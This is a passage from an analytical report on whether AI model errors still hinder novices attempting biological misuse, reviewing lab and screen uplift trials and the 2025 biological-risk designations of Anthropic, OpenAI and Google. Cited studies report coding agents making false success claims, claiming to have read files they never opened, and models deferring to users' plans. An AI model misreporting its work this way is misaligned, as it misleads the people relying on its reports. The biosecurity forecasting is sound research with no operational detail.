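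Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) explain in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* that an agent is more dangerous if it can tell in advance which steps of a cyberattack will fail, because a failed step can alert the defenders. All the models they tested were overconfident, and reasoning models were no better than others. In one experiment, models could accept or decline programming jobs that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure, and half of the jobs were too hard for them. GPT-4.1 kept accepting almost every job and made no profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to decline about half and made a profit, although it got no better at telling which jobs it could do.

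### Review by another model

How well a model reviews work depends heavily on its instructions. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 difficult software tasks, of which they solved 22% to 35%. A fresh copy of the same model then read each solution, without being able to run it, and estimated the chance that it worked. With ordinary instructions, reviewers rated 72% of the failed solutions at least 70% likely to work. When they were told to look for bugs, that share fell to 45%. The instruction to look for bugs lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence in working and failed solutions alike. The other two models lost more confidence in failed solutions than in working ones, though the difference could be due to chance.

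Checks during the work were no better. As Claude Opus 4.5 progressed, its average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% to 17%. The estimate fell slightly more on tasks it went on to complete (46 percentage points) than on those it failed (38), so a user who stopped whenever it dropped would have abandoned many attempts that would have succeeded.

A newer model with a good checklist does far better. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports in which agents told programmers what they had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. It then tested whether GPT-6 Astra could find such claims, given the reports and the full records of the work. With a simple request to find them, the model caught 60% and wrongly flagged about 4% of the sound ones. With a procedure based on the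 kinds of false claim seen in earlier cases, it caught 87% and wrongly flagged about 2%.

Models also miss mistakes because they don't read all of the work they are reviewing. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on reviewing sets of files containing planted defects. The models reported 83% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 2% when they had not. Overall, they reported about half, which implies that they had read all the relevant lines for only about 60% of the defects. Every set of files was small enough for the models to read in full, yet in 68% of reviews the model left at least one file unopened. In four out of five of those reviews, it either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the unopened files.

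A novice therefore can't tell from a clean review whether the work is sound. Reports of problems are more trustworthy. *AgentSWE* (2026) checked agents' final reports against the records of their work and found that the records contradicted nine reports, all of them reports of success. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports of failure or partial completion.

### Tests, proofs and sources

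Outside checks catch errors that a model would never suspect, but only the kinds they cover. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), agents did office work by writing code for a company's business software. A wrong field name triggered an error message immediately, so the agent could fix it, but a bad business decision triggered none, and the agent almost always reported success. For example, one agent invented a rule that damaged LED boards belong in the fridge and wrote working code to put them there.

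Proof checkers have the same limit, because they verify that a proof establishes the statement they receive, not that the statement is the one the user needed. Khaitan and colleagues had all of GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's solutions checked in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Besides nine genuine solutions, the model produced two proofs that were valid only because the researchers had left a condition out of the question.

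A model can catch factual errors by checking a source, which serves the same purpose as a test. Epstein (2026), in *AusClinBench*, asked 28 models about current Australian medical rules, such as which vaccines the state pays for. He asked each question once on its own and once with the relevant rule attached. On the questions suited to this comparison, attaching the rule corrected 684 of 765 wrong answers and made 26 right answers wrong. Search could do no better than this, because Epstein supplied the exact passage, whereas a model working alone has to realise that it needs to look and then find the right source. Without the rule, the best model answered 7% of questions wrongly instead of saying that it didn't know, and the worst did so on 48%.

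### Why the barrier should fall first for digital misuse

A programmer can rerun a failed program with little effort, and an error message often identifies the faulty line. The man with the washing machine had no error message, and he couldn't tell from the broken machine whether he had bought the wrong pump or connected the right one badly. He also discovered the mistake too late to try again, so it doesn't count towards the detection rate.

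Suppose, as an invented example, that users of the same model miss 10% of its errors when they write software and 80% in a physical project, because they notice them too late or not at all. To give both users the same chance of finishing equally long plans, the model would have to make roughly an eighth as many errors in the physical project, which takes three halvings of the error rate. If the rate halved once a year, the accidental barrier would last about three years longer for the physical project, and longer still if the user couldn't repeat steps.

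No published study appears to measure self-checking in physical work. The nearest evidence comes from slow experiments on computers. In *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent trying to improve a machine-learning method said that results "should improve substantially" before it had any. Its final average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the existing method. When results were poor, agents tended to blame their settings or too little training instead of questioning the approach. A person in a workshop or laboratory, waiting weeks for an unclear result, would probably find it even harder to identify the faulty step.

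An attacker can test a program on his own computer as often as he likes, but he can't rehearse on the victim's real network, where a failed attempt may give him away. Model errors will therefore probably stop hindering misuse first in digital work that he can test in private. They will probably also stop being a hindrance early in the parts of a physical project done on a computer, such as calculations, while the steps done by hand remain exposed to error.

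### Errors that survive checking

If the model and its reviewer have learned the same falsehood, the review will confirm it. Churilov's five models, for example, invented many of the same software packages. Kaddour and colleagues had their three models predict, before any work began, whether each software task would succeed. All three agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When the models instead looked for bugs in finished work, they agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of those shared judgments were right. Agreement among three models is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks, especially to a novice.

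Models also tend to go along with what the user wants to do. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four models business data in which two things were correlated but neither was shown to cause the other. When he asked for an academic assessment, the models pointed this out 92% to 100% of the time. When he asked for practical advice, they did so only 7% to 18% of the time, and otherwise gave advice that the data could not support. After he asked them once to reconsider the causal relationships, they gave the warning in 71% to 100% of cases. So the models could identify the flaw but usually didn't mention it when giving practical advice. But Okumura's request directed them to the flaw, and a novice with a bad plan wouldn't know what to ask about.

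The model may also lack the facts needed to find the error. It has a record of its advice but not of what the user did. A beginner who writes that he followed the instructions may have skipped a step, misread a label or bought a substitute, and left this out because he didn't know it mattered. In Smyth's reviews, agents found almost no defects when they hadn't seen all the evidence, even though they could have opened the files. In a physical project, the evidence may never reach the model. Photographs and instrument readings would help, so the detection rate for physical work could rise as users share more of them, even if the models stay the same.

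### What would measure the detection rate

To calculate *d*, researchers would need a list of all the errors in a long piece of work, a record of which ones the model or its user noticed in time to fix them, and a count of the correct steps that the checker rejected. Some existing studies of computer work measure something similar. Yang and colleagues measured both detection and false alarms with a current model, but they looked for false claims in finished reports, not for errors in time to fix them. Smyth and colleagues measured how well agents find defects that somebody else has planted, and a model may be worse at finding its own. For software, a forecaster could reasonably try values from 0.5 to 0.9, using the higher values for work with good automatic tests.

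Better figures for software should be fairly easy to get. Agents' logs already record failed tests and repairs, so researchers could count the errors that agents caught and compare them with those that remained at the end. Repeating the count for each new model would give forecasters the trend they need but don't have. The closest evidence available is on models' stated confidence, and it is mixed. Barkan and colleagues found that overconfidence was falling in successive Claude models but not in GPT or Llama models, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that one of Google's newest models was the worst of the 15 models.

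For physical work, someone would have to watch novices carry out a harmless project with a model's help. For each piece of wrong advice and each slip by the participant, observers would record who noticed it, when, and what it took to recover. They would also have to record what the participant told the model, to separate errors the model overlooked from errors it could not have detected. Until such a study exists, forecasts for physical projects should give a date for each of several values of *d*, including one close to zero.

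## Trials of whether wrong advice stops people

The closest thing to such a study took place in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology, gave 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the results.

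The tasks were harmless stand-ins for steps in making a virus: a warm-up, three core tasks (culture, assembly and production) and a measurement task. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They chose materials from a list that included useless ones, and they could try as often as they liked. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and, for the last two weeks, GPT-5. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so those filters can't explain the result. The scientists who judged the work didn't know which group it came from.

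| Task | Succeeded with AI and internet | Succeeded with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 82% | 78% |
| Culture | 69% | 55% |
| Assembly | 16% | 18% |
| Production | 18% | 12% |
| Measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row was the trial's main outcome. Four people completed all three core tasks with AI and five without it, which surprised many experts. But with only nine successes in total, different results for one or two people could have reversed the order. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

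Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model, an analysis they added after the trial. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes no effect and some harm, although they put the chance of a benefit at about 85%. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. So the trial can't show whether mid-2025 models helped novices a little or not at all, but it makes a fivefold improvement very unlikely.

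Multiplying average success rates is misleading here too. Participants had to succeed at culture before they could attempt production, so anyone who succeeded at both assembly and production had completed all three core tasks. If success at assembly and production had been independent, about two people in each group would have completed all three. Four did in one group and five in the other, presumably because some novices were better than others.

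### Getting further and still failing

People with AI did get further. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on every step except the last one of the assembly task. AI users also succeeded at culture about six days earlier on average. Among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% of those with AI succeeded at culture, compared with 63% of those without it, a statistically significant difference.

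Participants got the general step-by-step instructions they needed for culture. Assembly required the model to analyse the particular case and recommend specific materials, and it often recommended the wrong ones. The AI group made its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but did not make a correct one any sooner.

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong or incomplete answer, or to know what to ask next. The participants did notice that something was wrong, but that is much easier than working out which answers are false. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

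Using the models more didn't clearly help either. AI users sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but neither how much they used the models nor how many photographs they uploaded predicted success at culture, the only task with enough successes for this analysis. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. That is consistent with participants mainly lacking manual skill, but for most of 2026 the published results couldn't distinguish this explanation from one based on wrong advice.

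### What the laboratory notebooks showed

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, asked in a post for METR how anyone could search hundreds of pages for the models' wrong advice. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and RAND, a research institute, published an answer for part of the assembly task. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, describes how the team read the participants' conversations with the models and compared them with the participants' laboratory notebooks.

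The team concentrated on the decision of what inputs to use and how to combine them. Participants could make this decision entirely on a computer, so AI should have been especially useful for it. Mistakes at this step would also ruin everything that followed.

In the AI group, 60 people requested materials, but only 29 had a plan that could have worked, based on notebook records of what each person used in their last attempt. Another 27 had the wrong inputs, and four had the right inputs but the wrong method. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on work was 41% among those with a workable plan. The original analysis suggested a rate of 21%, because 56 people had requested the right materials and the 44 of them who failed seemed to have known what to do. Many of the 56, however, had also requested wrong materials.

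The whole AI group of 77 therefore divides as follows:

- 17 never requested materials.
- 31 were using the wrong inputs or the wrong method when they stopped.
- 17 had a workable plan but failed to carry it out.
- 12 succeeded.

This is the best available measurement of the accidental barrier in physical work. Of the 65 people who failed, 31 (48%) had a plan that could not have worked. The share rises to 65% if we exclude the 17 who never got started, some of whom had probably dropped out of the trial. Under the definition in the first section's sample forecast, the barrier is gone when wrong advice accounts for no more than 10% of failures, so it clearly still existed for this task in mid-2025.

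However, a wrong plan is not always the reason someone fails. If the 31 had received perfect advice and then done as well at the bench as the 29, about 13 more people would have succeeded and the other 18 would still have failed. So 48% of the failures involved a wrong plan, but only about 20% happened because of one. The second figure is probably too high, because people who chose the right inputs may also have been more careful at the bench. At the extreme, all 31 would have failed at the bench even with perfect advice, which would make the hands-on success rate 20% instead of 41%. Forecasters who set a limit on failures caused by wrong advice need to specify whether they are counting every failure that involved a wrong plan or only those that better advice would have prevented.

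The notebooks show what people did, but not whether the person or the model was at fault. Some of the 31 may have misunderstood good advice or left out something the model needed to know. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect advice, and that mid-2025 models coped much worse with badly written questions than 2026 models do. Who was at fault matters less for forecasting when the barrier will end, because a model that can work out what a confused novice meant to ask removes both kinds of failure.

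The errors were hard to find, even though participants had unlimited attempts and could send anything they made for testing and get the result within a day. More than half of the people who requested materials were still following an unworkable plan when they gave up or ran out of time. They could see that it hadn't worked but not why. The recount doesn't give a value for the detection rate, *d*, because it covers only each person's last attempt and so leaves out any errors that people found and corrected earlier. But it suggests that the calculation for physical work should include values of *d* close to zero.

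Twelve people succeeded at assembly with AI and 14 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so the result doesn't show that the models made people worse at it. Novices without AI presumably chose wrong inputs too. The models' errors cancelled most of the help they might have given. A developer who saw only the uplift figure could conclude that AI couldn't help novices with this task, when correcting a single answer may have been enough to make it quite helpful.

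### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Before the recount, many people took the trial as support for the older idea that biology depends heavily on *tacit knowledge*, which is skill that people learn only by doing and find hard to put into words. A repair guide can tell a beginner to tighten a plastic fitting until it is snug, but he may have to crack one to learn how tight that is. If biology does depend heavily on such knowledge, a chatbot's advice won't help a novice much, however accurate it is.

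Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons programmes, made the best-known case for this view in her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*. She studied past programmes, including the Soviet and American ones, and argued that materials and written instructions were not enough. Know-how stayed with the people and teams who had built it, and secrecy and bad management kept it from spreading. Governments with money and trained scientists struggled for years, so a lone beginner should do much worse. Kathleen Vogel, who has made similar arguments, sat on the Active Site trial's advisory board.

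In October 2026, SecureBio's Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak disputed this position in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They argue that the term "tacit knowledge" groups together skills that differ enormously in difficulty. By their estimate, people pick up basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor and in weeks without one. Learning to follow a documented procedure from start to finish takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions, or to diagnose a failure that nobody has written about, can take years. They accept that this last kind of expert judgment is a real barrier but claim that the simplest route to harm doesn't need it.

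To show that basic skills are common, they cite the 131,500 biology and biomedicine degrees that American universities awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an annual competition in engineering living things. These numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because most of those students had teachers, working equipment and somebody to ask when things went wrong. A person planning an attack would lack at least some of that.

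The Active Site trial is better evidence because its novices had no teachers. The organisers had expected culture to be difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the participants managed it using only the internet. This is strong evidence against the view that all laboratory skills are a major barrier. However, of the 29 people with a workable plan for assembly, 17 failed to carry it out, despite having weeks to practise and ample materials.

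For assembly, then, getting a workable plan was about as hard as carrying it out. About 48% of those who requested materials ended up with a workable plan, and at most 41% of those succeeded in the lab. Nobody has published a similar recount for production, where success was almost as rare, so it isn't known how many of those failures began with bad advice.

The trial can't refute Ouagrham-Gormley, though, because she was writing about whole programmes. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and let people attempt the tasks separately rather than as one project. They warn against concluding that their participants could have set up a laboratory or completed a real project alone. Jia and colleagues don't deny that judgment matters. The two sides disagree about how much expert judgment the easiest harmful project requires, and no harmless trial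 can settle that directly.

The answer affects how much protection the accidental barrier provides. In the formula for long plans, *c* is the chance of getting through the steps that AI can't help with. If Ouagrham-Gormley is right, *c* is tiny, and novices will mostly go on failing after AI errors have disappeared. If SecureBio is right, *c* is much larger, so wrong advice has provided a good part of the protection, and more will be lost when the errors stop. People who think tacit knowledge matters little therefore have the most reason to worry about models becoming reliable.

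AI could also reduce the need for the harder parts of tacit knowledge. Judging why something failed partly requires reasoning from evidence, which a model may learn to do from photographs and measurements. People would still need manual skill, at least until machines do the work. So *c* isn't constant, and a forecaster who fixes it at the 2025 level assumes that AI will never help with troubleshooting.

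SecureBio is arguing for a position on this question, and its staff produced both the October essay and, with RAND, the November recount. Mak is an author of both. That is a reason for someone else to repeat the recount, but it gives little reason to doubt the counts, which come from notebooks the participants wrote before anyone was arguing about them.

### Why novices do better on a screen

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a computer-based study by researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio and elsewhere, found a much larger effect with models from the same period. In the study, 57 novices worked on difficult problems from eight sets of biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Some used several AI models and some had only the internet. The paper describes those with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is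 a ratio of odds. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, or nearly three and a half times as high.

With AI, novices also beat experts who had only the internet and 15 to 30 minutes per question on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison. But the novices were still wrong more than four times out of five, and a large relative improvement doesn't show that errors have stopped mattering. If a project needed two answers as hard as these, a novice would get both right about 3% of the time with AI and about 0.25% of the time without it. AI would make success nearly twelve times as likely, but about 97 out of 100 attempts would still fail.

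More surprisingly, the novices with AI often did worse than the models did alone. On one set of questions, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices with AI scored 25%. On another, the scores were 61% and 42%.

About 83% of the AI users tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models, but their checks weren't very good. When AI users said they were completely sure of an answer, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for people without AI who were equally sure. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

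Users are an additional source of error, and for now their errors add to the protection against misuse. That added protection could disappear quickly, even without a new model, if novices learn to trust the model over their own judgment or if agents do the computer work without asking them. But more trust also makes the model's remaining errors harder to catch, so what novices gain from deferring depends on the model being right much more often than they are. Zhang and colleagues found one set of questions on which people and models together beat the best model alone, by 28% to 21%, so deferring isn't always better.

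Both groups also did about equally well on one long task for which the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper. The researchers suspect that this removed the need to search, where AI would have helped most. If they are right, some of the uplift in the other tests came from help with finding information rather than reasoning about it. The result is not very reliable, though, because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

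The same generation of models helped a lot on a screen but little in a laboratory. Manual work explains part of the difference, but the recount of the assembly task shows that it can't explain all of it, since choosing the inputs required no manual work. Hong and colleagues offer a better explanation. Experts write the questions in biology tests, using the right technical terms and including what the model needs to know, whereas a novice in the laboratory has to write his own questions and may not know which facts matter. A mid-2025 model would often answer even if the question left those facts out.

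Zhang and colleagues remark that refusing to answer is often less effective at hindering misuse than giving a plausible but wrong answer. Someone who is refused knows to look elsewhere, while a wrong answer makes him more confident and wastes his effort. The study didn't randomly assign people to refusals and wrong answers, so this is an impression and not a measured effect. But nearly 90% of its AI users gave no sign of having trouble with the models' safeguards. If the remark is correct, developers of more reliable models will lose the deterrent effect of wrong answers and have to rely on refusals, which are less effective.

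### Plans that improve but still fail

Anthropic has run several trials in which people write plans, which test a whole project instead of single questions and don't depend on manual skill. In its early 2025 trials, novices wrote somewhat better plans with Claude than without it, but even the highest-scoring plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. These trials were very small, with around ten people. Similar trials contributed to Anthropic's decision to strengthen its safeguards that May.

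Participants in later trials had doctorates in biology. In 2025, those using Claude Opus 4.5 scored about twice as high on a planning task as those with only the internet. In a 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview with 33 people, those with AI earned 64% of the available marks and those without it earned 37%, a statistically significant difference. The reviewers still judged none of the plans fully viable.

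These results are the strongest evidence that errors still mattered after the summer of 2025. Trained biologists should catch many of the mistakes that defeat a novice, and the model was far better than anything the Active Site participants had. If the biologists' plans still contained fatal flaws, a novice's plans would too.

They should not be given too much weight, for two reasons. First, as in the study by Gupta and colleagues, nobody carried out the plans. Second, reviewers who compare a plan with a perfect one will tend to find something wrong with it, so a plan can be rated "not fully viable" even if its errors would not stop a capable person.

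Few trials compare experts with novices. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, 50 people with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about how to create a biological threat. Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, but we would expect experts to gain more if knowledge helps people separate good answers from bad ones. If so, model errors should stop hindering experts first, and trials with novices will detect the change late.

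No hands-on trial appears to have tested whether wrong advice stops trained biologists. Apart from Active Site's trial, the main public one is the 2025 pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, in which about ten employees without laboratory experience tried to complete a procedure lasting several days. The results slightly favoured AI, and wrong answers delayed some participants. With so few people, the pilot could only show that such a trial was feasible.

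### Newer models and the next trial

Rodriguez and colleagues report that mid-2025 models made several consequential mistakes in the assembly task that 2026 models no longer make, and they expect that future trials could therefore find more uplift. Their result covers only the models' advice, and a new trial would have to show that novices act on the better advice and succeed. Still, the result suggests that the part of the barrier most visible in the notebooks lasted little more than a year after it was measured.

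By a rough calculation, if everyone who requested materials had ended up with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, 25 people would have completed the assembly task instead of 12. That is 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group. One in three of those who succeeded at assembly went on to complete all three core tasks. If that proportion held, the share completing all three would rise from 5% to about 11%. Both estimates are generous, because the extra people would probably be less skilled than the original 12. But they assume better advice on only one decision, and better models would presumably help with production as well.

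Models in late 2026 still make poor decisions about laboratory work. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested five AI agents on 20 real decisions about what to do next, taken from the records of drug-discovery and genomics laboratories. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, each meeting about 41% of the criteria. The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint was often enough to show that they had the relevant knowledge.

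That last finding means that models are more useful to experts, who can supply the hint, than to novices. It also means that a fairly small improvement in how models apply their knowledge could make a large difference to novices. The 41% needs some caution. The criteria follow what each laboratory actually decided, so an agent that proposed a different but sensible experiment would lose marks, and each agent attempted each task only once. Choosing the next step in original research is also harder than following an established procedure, which is what the Active Site participants were trying to do.

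OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* may offer a better measure. It introduced a set of 100 routine tasks in November 2026, which tests whether agents can interpret raw results, including failed experiments and ambiguous images. A model needs this ability to notice that a user has gone wrong. Scores on these tasks over several generations of models would be a useful but indirect guide to the detection rate in physical work.

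Active Site has said it will repeat its trial as models improve, but it does not appear to have published a second one as of early December 2026. Righetti, writing for METR, would like such trials every six months. Active Site's first trial cost $1.9 million, but he considers staffing a bigger problem than money because the trial took a team of four over a year.

A repeat trial of the same size could easily miss a real improvement. If better advice raised completion of the three core tasks to 11% while the internet group stayed at 6.6%, a trial would need more than 500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the same statistical test. With 77 in each group, it would most likely find no significant difference again, and many readers would conclude that nothing had changed since 2025.

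A trial that counted unworkable plans would need far fewer people. In 2025, 31 of the 60 AI users who requested materials (52%) finished with the wrong inputs or method. If newer models had reduced that share to 10%, two or three dozen participants would be enough to detect the drop, and they could stop before any lab work. Researchers would need to give them the same decision, let them write their own questions, and record what they chose and whether any error came from the model or the participant. They should also recount the original internet group's plans to show how often novices choose badly without AI advice.

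## What the 2025 biological-risk designations show

Developers can't wait a year for a laboratory trial before each model release. Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each released a model with extra protections against biological misuse and published their reasons. None claimed that its model could take a novice all the way to a weapon, and all three reported errors that would still hinder misuse.

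### The three announcements

Anthropic made the first of these designations in May, for Claude Opus 4. The company's safety policy sets *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model reaches the relevant threshold if it can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" (science, technology, engineering or mathematics) in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such a model needs AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include filters on inputs and outputs and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic gave Opus 4 these protections but said it had "not yet determined" whether the model required them, and that it might remove them if it found the model was below the threshold.

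The test results pointed in different directions:

| Test | Opus 4's result | Where Anthropic drew the line |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with people | 2.53 times the score without AI | 2.8 or less is acceptable, 5 or more adds significant risk |
| First long virology task | 83% (best of five attempts) | under 50% rules the threshold out, over 80% rules it in |
| Second long virology task | 72% (success within five attempts) | the same |
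| Virology Capabilities Test | above the experts' average | the experts' average, 22.1% |
| Weapons knowledge questions | better than experts on 17 of 33 | 27 of 33 |

The planning result was on the safe side of Anthropic's threshold, but Anthropic thought it too close to rely on. That caution seems right, because each group had only eight to ten people. Scores averaged 25% without AI and 63% with Opus 4, each plus or minus 13 points. If those are margins of error, the true ratio between them could be anywhere from 1.3 to 6. All the participants still made critical errors. Experts from the consultancy Deloitte, who questioned the model separately, also found errors that would have stopped many attackers.

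The scores on the virology tasks overstate the model's reliability because it had five attempts. A model that succeeds within five attempts 72% of the time succeeds on a single attempt between 22% and 72% of the time. The rate is 22% if every attempt has the same independent chance of success, and 72% if the model always succeeds on some parts and always fails on the rest. A novice who can't tell which of five answers is right gets only the single-attempt rate.

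In July, OpenAI said it would treat ChatGPT agent, a model that browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer, as having "High" capability in biology. A model is High if it could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". OpenAI wrote in the *ChatGPT agent* system card that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this and was taking a "precautionary approach". Its earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of High, and the new one was slightly better. OpenAI argued that a series of individually minor improvements could take a model past the threshold.

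The tests showed no big jump over earlier models. On 350 questions about problems in virology laboratories, the agent did no better than earlier models. On open-ended questions about faulty laboratory procedures, it beat them but scored below the median expert's 42%. SecureBio found it roughly as good as o3, except at combining many sources. On ten very hard questions that required this, it got four right, while o3 averaged 1.5. Novices who took quizzes with the agent scored at most six points higher than novices without it. But they used a version close to the public product, so we can't tell the effect of its errors from that of its refusals.

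OpenAI also had seven outside experts try a version without safeguards for three to five hours each. They rated its answers to biology questions about as highly as a specialist's, but they also found incorrect details that could set "semi-experienced actors" back by months and cost them thousands of dollars. Such errors are the accidental barrier, and OpenAI described them in the same document that announced the designation. The experts thought the real danger would come from a resourceful, persistent novice, which fits the earlier calculations, where the number of retries a person could make greatly affected the chance of success.

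Google's announcement followed in August, with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) describes the relevant threshold, which Google calls a *critical capability level*, as the ability to "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols", making that actor substantially more able to cause a mass casualty event. Google also has a lower alert threshold. According to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, a model that reaches the alert threshold may reach the critical level before Google next tests it. Google found that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold. It could not rule out that the model had also reached the critical level, and wrote that it needed more research to decide.

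Deep Think beat earlier Gemini models on every multiple-choice test Google reported. But Google based its biological-risk designation mainly on the model's general abilities and the judgment of 15 experts, eight internal and seven external. The experts estimated that the model gave substantial uplift over web search at some stages of an attack, though Google published no figures for this. Independent testers found that the model's answers varied and occasionally contained inaccuracies that "require expert knowledge to identify".

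No other developer appears to have made a comparable designation in 2025. Ho and Berg examined eight developers around the time of Anthropic's announcement and found no published information about biological-risk testing from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists no human uplift trial by Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. In September, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) described instructions to refuse requests for help with weapons, but these are a deliberate safeguard and don't show what the model could do without them. Several of these companies release open-weight models, and forecasters should not expect a designation to mark the point when those models' errors stop hindering misuse. They would have to estimate it from closed models and the usual lag between closed and open-weight models.

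### "Has crossed" and "cannot be ruled out"

Anthropic distinguishes between rule-out tests, where a poor score shows that a model is below the threshold, and rule-in tests, where a good score shows that it is above. A good score on a rule-out test proves much less. Being able to name the parts of a washing machine, for example, is probably necessary for repairing one, but it isn't enough.

In 2025 Anthropic relied mostly on rule-out tests, because rule-in tests usually require trials with people and are much harder to run. Its policy also required the stronger protections for a model unless Anthropic had determined that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold. So the designation of Opus 4 meant only that Anthropic's tests could no longer show that the model was safe without those protections.

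Suppose a developer is 95% confident that its estimate of when its models will cross a threshold is within two years of the true date, and it designates them once the chance that they have crossed reaches 10%. If the estimate's error follows a bell curve, the designation will come about 16 months before the estimated date. If better tests narrowed the margin to one year, it would come only about eight months before. Better tests can therefore postpone a designation without any change in the models. A precautionary designation shows when the developer lost confidence in the barrier that errors pose to misuse, which depends on the tests and on how much risk the developer tolerates.

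The date of the designation also depended partly on when Anthropic had a new top model to release. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Anthropic decided to give its next top model the stronger protections even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted the protections ready before they were required, and it wanted practice running them.

Active Site's trial that summer provides direct evidence that model errors were still a barrier to misuse. Participants could use Opus 4 and, near the end, GPT-5, which OpenAI also treated as High, yet about half of the AI users who requested materials for the assembly task finished with an unworkable plan.

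Even a confirmed crossing of one of the three thresholds would not have meant that a model's errors had stopped hindering misuse, because the thresholds all concern uplift. A model can help a great deal while its errors still cause most of the remaining failures.

### What the Virology Capabilities Test measures

All three developers used questions from some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio designed to measure practical laboratory knowledge. A typical question describes a problem in a virology laboratory, often with a picture, and asks which of several statements are true. In the format Anthropic used, an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. SecureBio tried to write questions whose answers nobody could find online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3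 outscored 94% of the experts tested.

That comparison did a lot to persuade people that models had caught up with specialists. But a model can beat the experts on this test without being reliable, partly because the marking is so strict. On a question with five statements, someone who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time gets the whole question right 22% of the time. Claude Mythos 5.1, a much newer model, scored 58% in Anthropic's 2026 tests, which would correspond to about 90% per statement. If a project depended on five questions this hard and allowed no second tries, the model would get all five right about 7% of the time.

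The format also affects what counts as expert level. On the version that OpenAI used, the average human score was 40%, and GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored higher. If beating that average had been enough for a designation, OpenAI would have had to make one a year earlier. Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also passed the experts' average, but released it without ASL-3 protections.

The test leaves out most of what makes a project fail. As in other biology tests, experts write the questions and include facts a novice might omit. The test also lists the correct statements, so the model only has to recognise them. Nobody has to carry out the advice, discover weeks later that it was wrong, or decide what to do next.

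Ho and Berg still consider it much more informative than the other public tests developers used. In one of those, models look for errors planted in published procedures, but a real attacker could read the correct version. By their count, question tests made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological-risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google's. They argue that low scores on such tests are reassuring, but that high scores are hard to interpret. By mid-2025, models had high scores on nearly all of them.

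### Righetti's method for estimating risk

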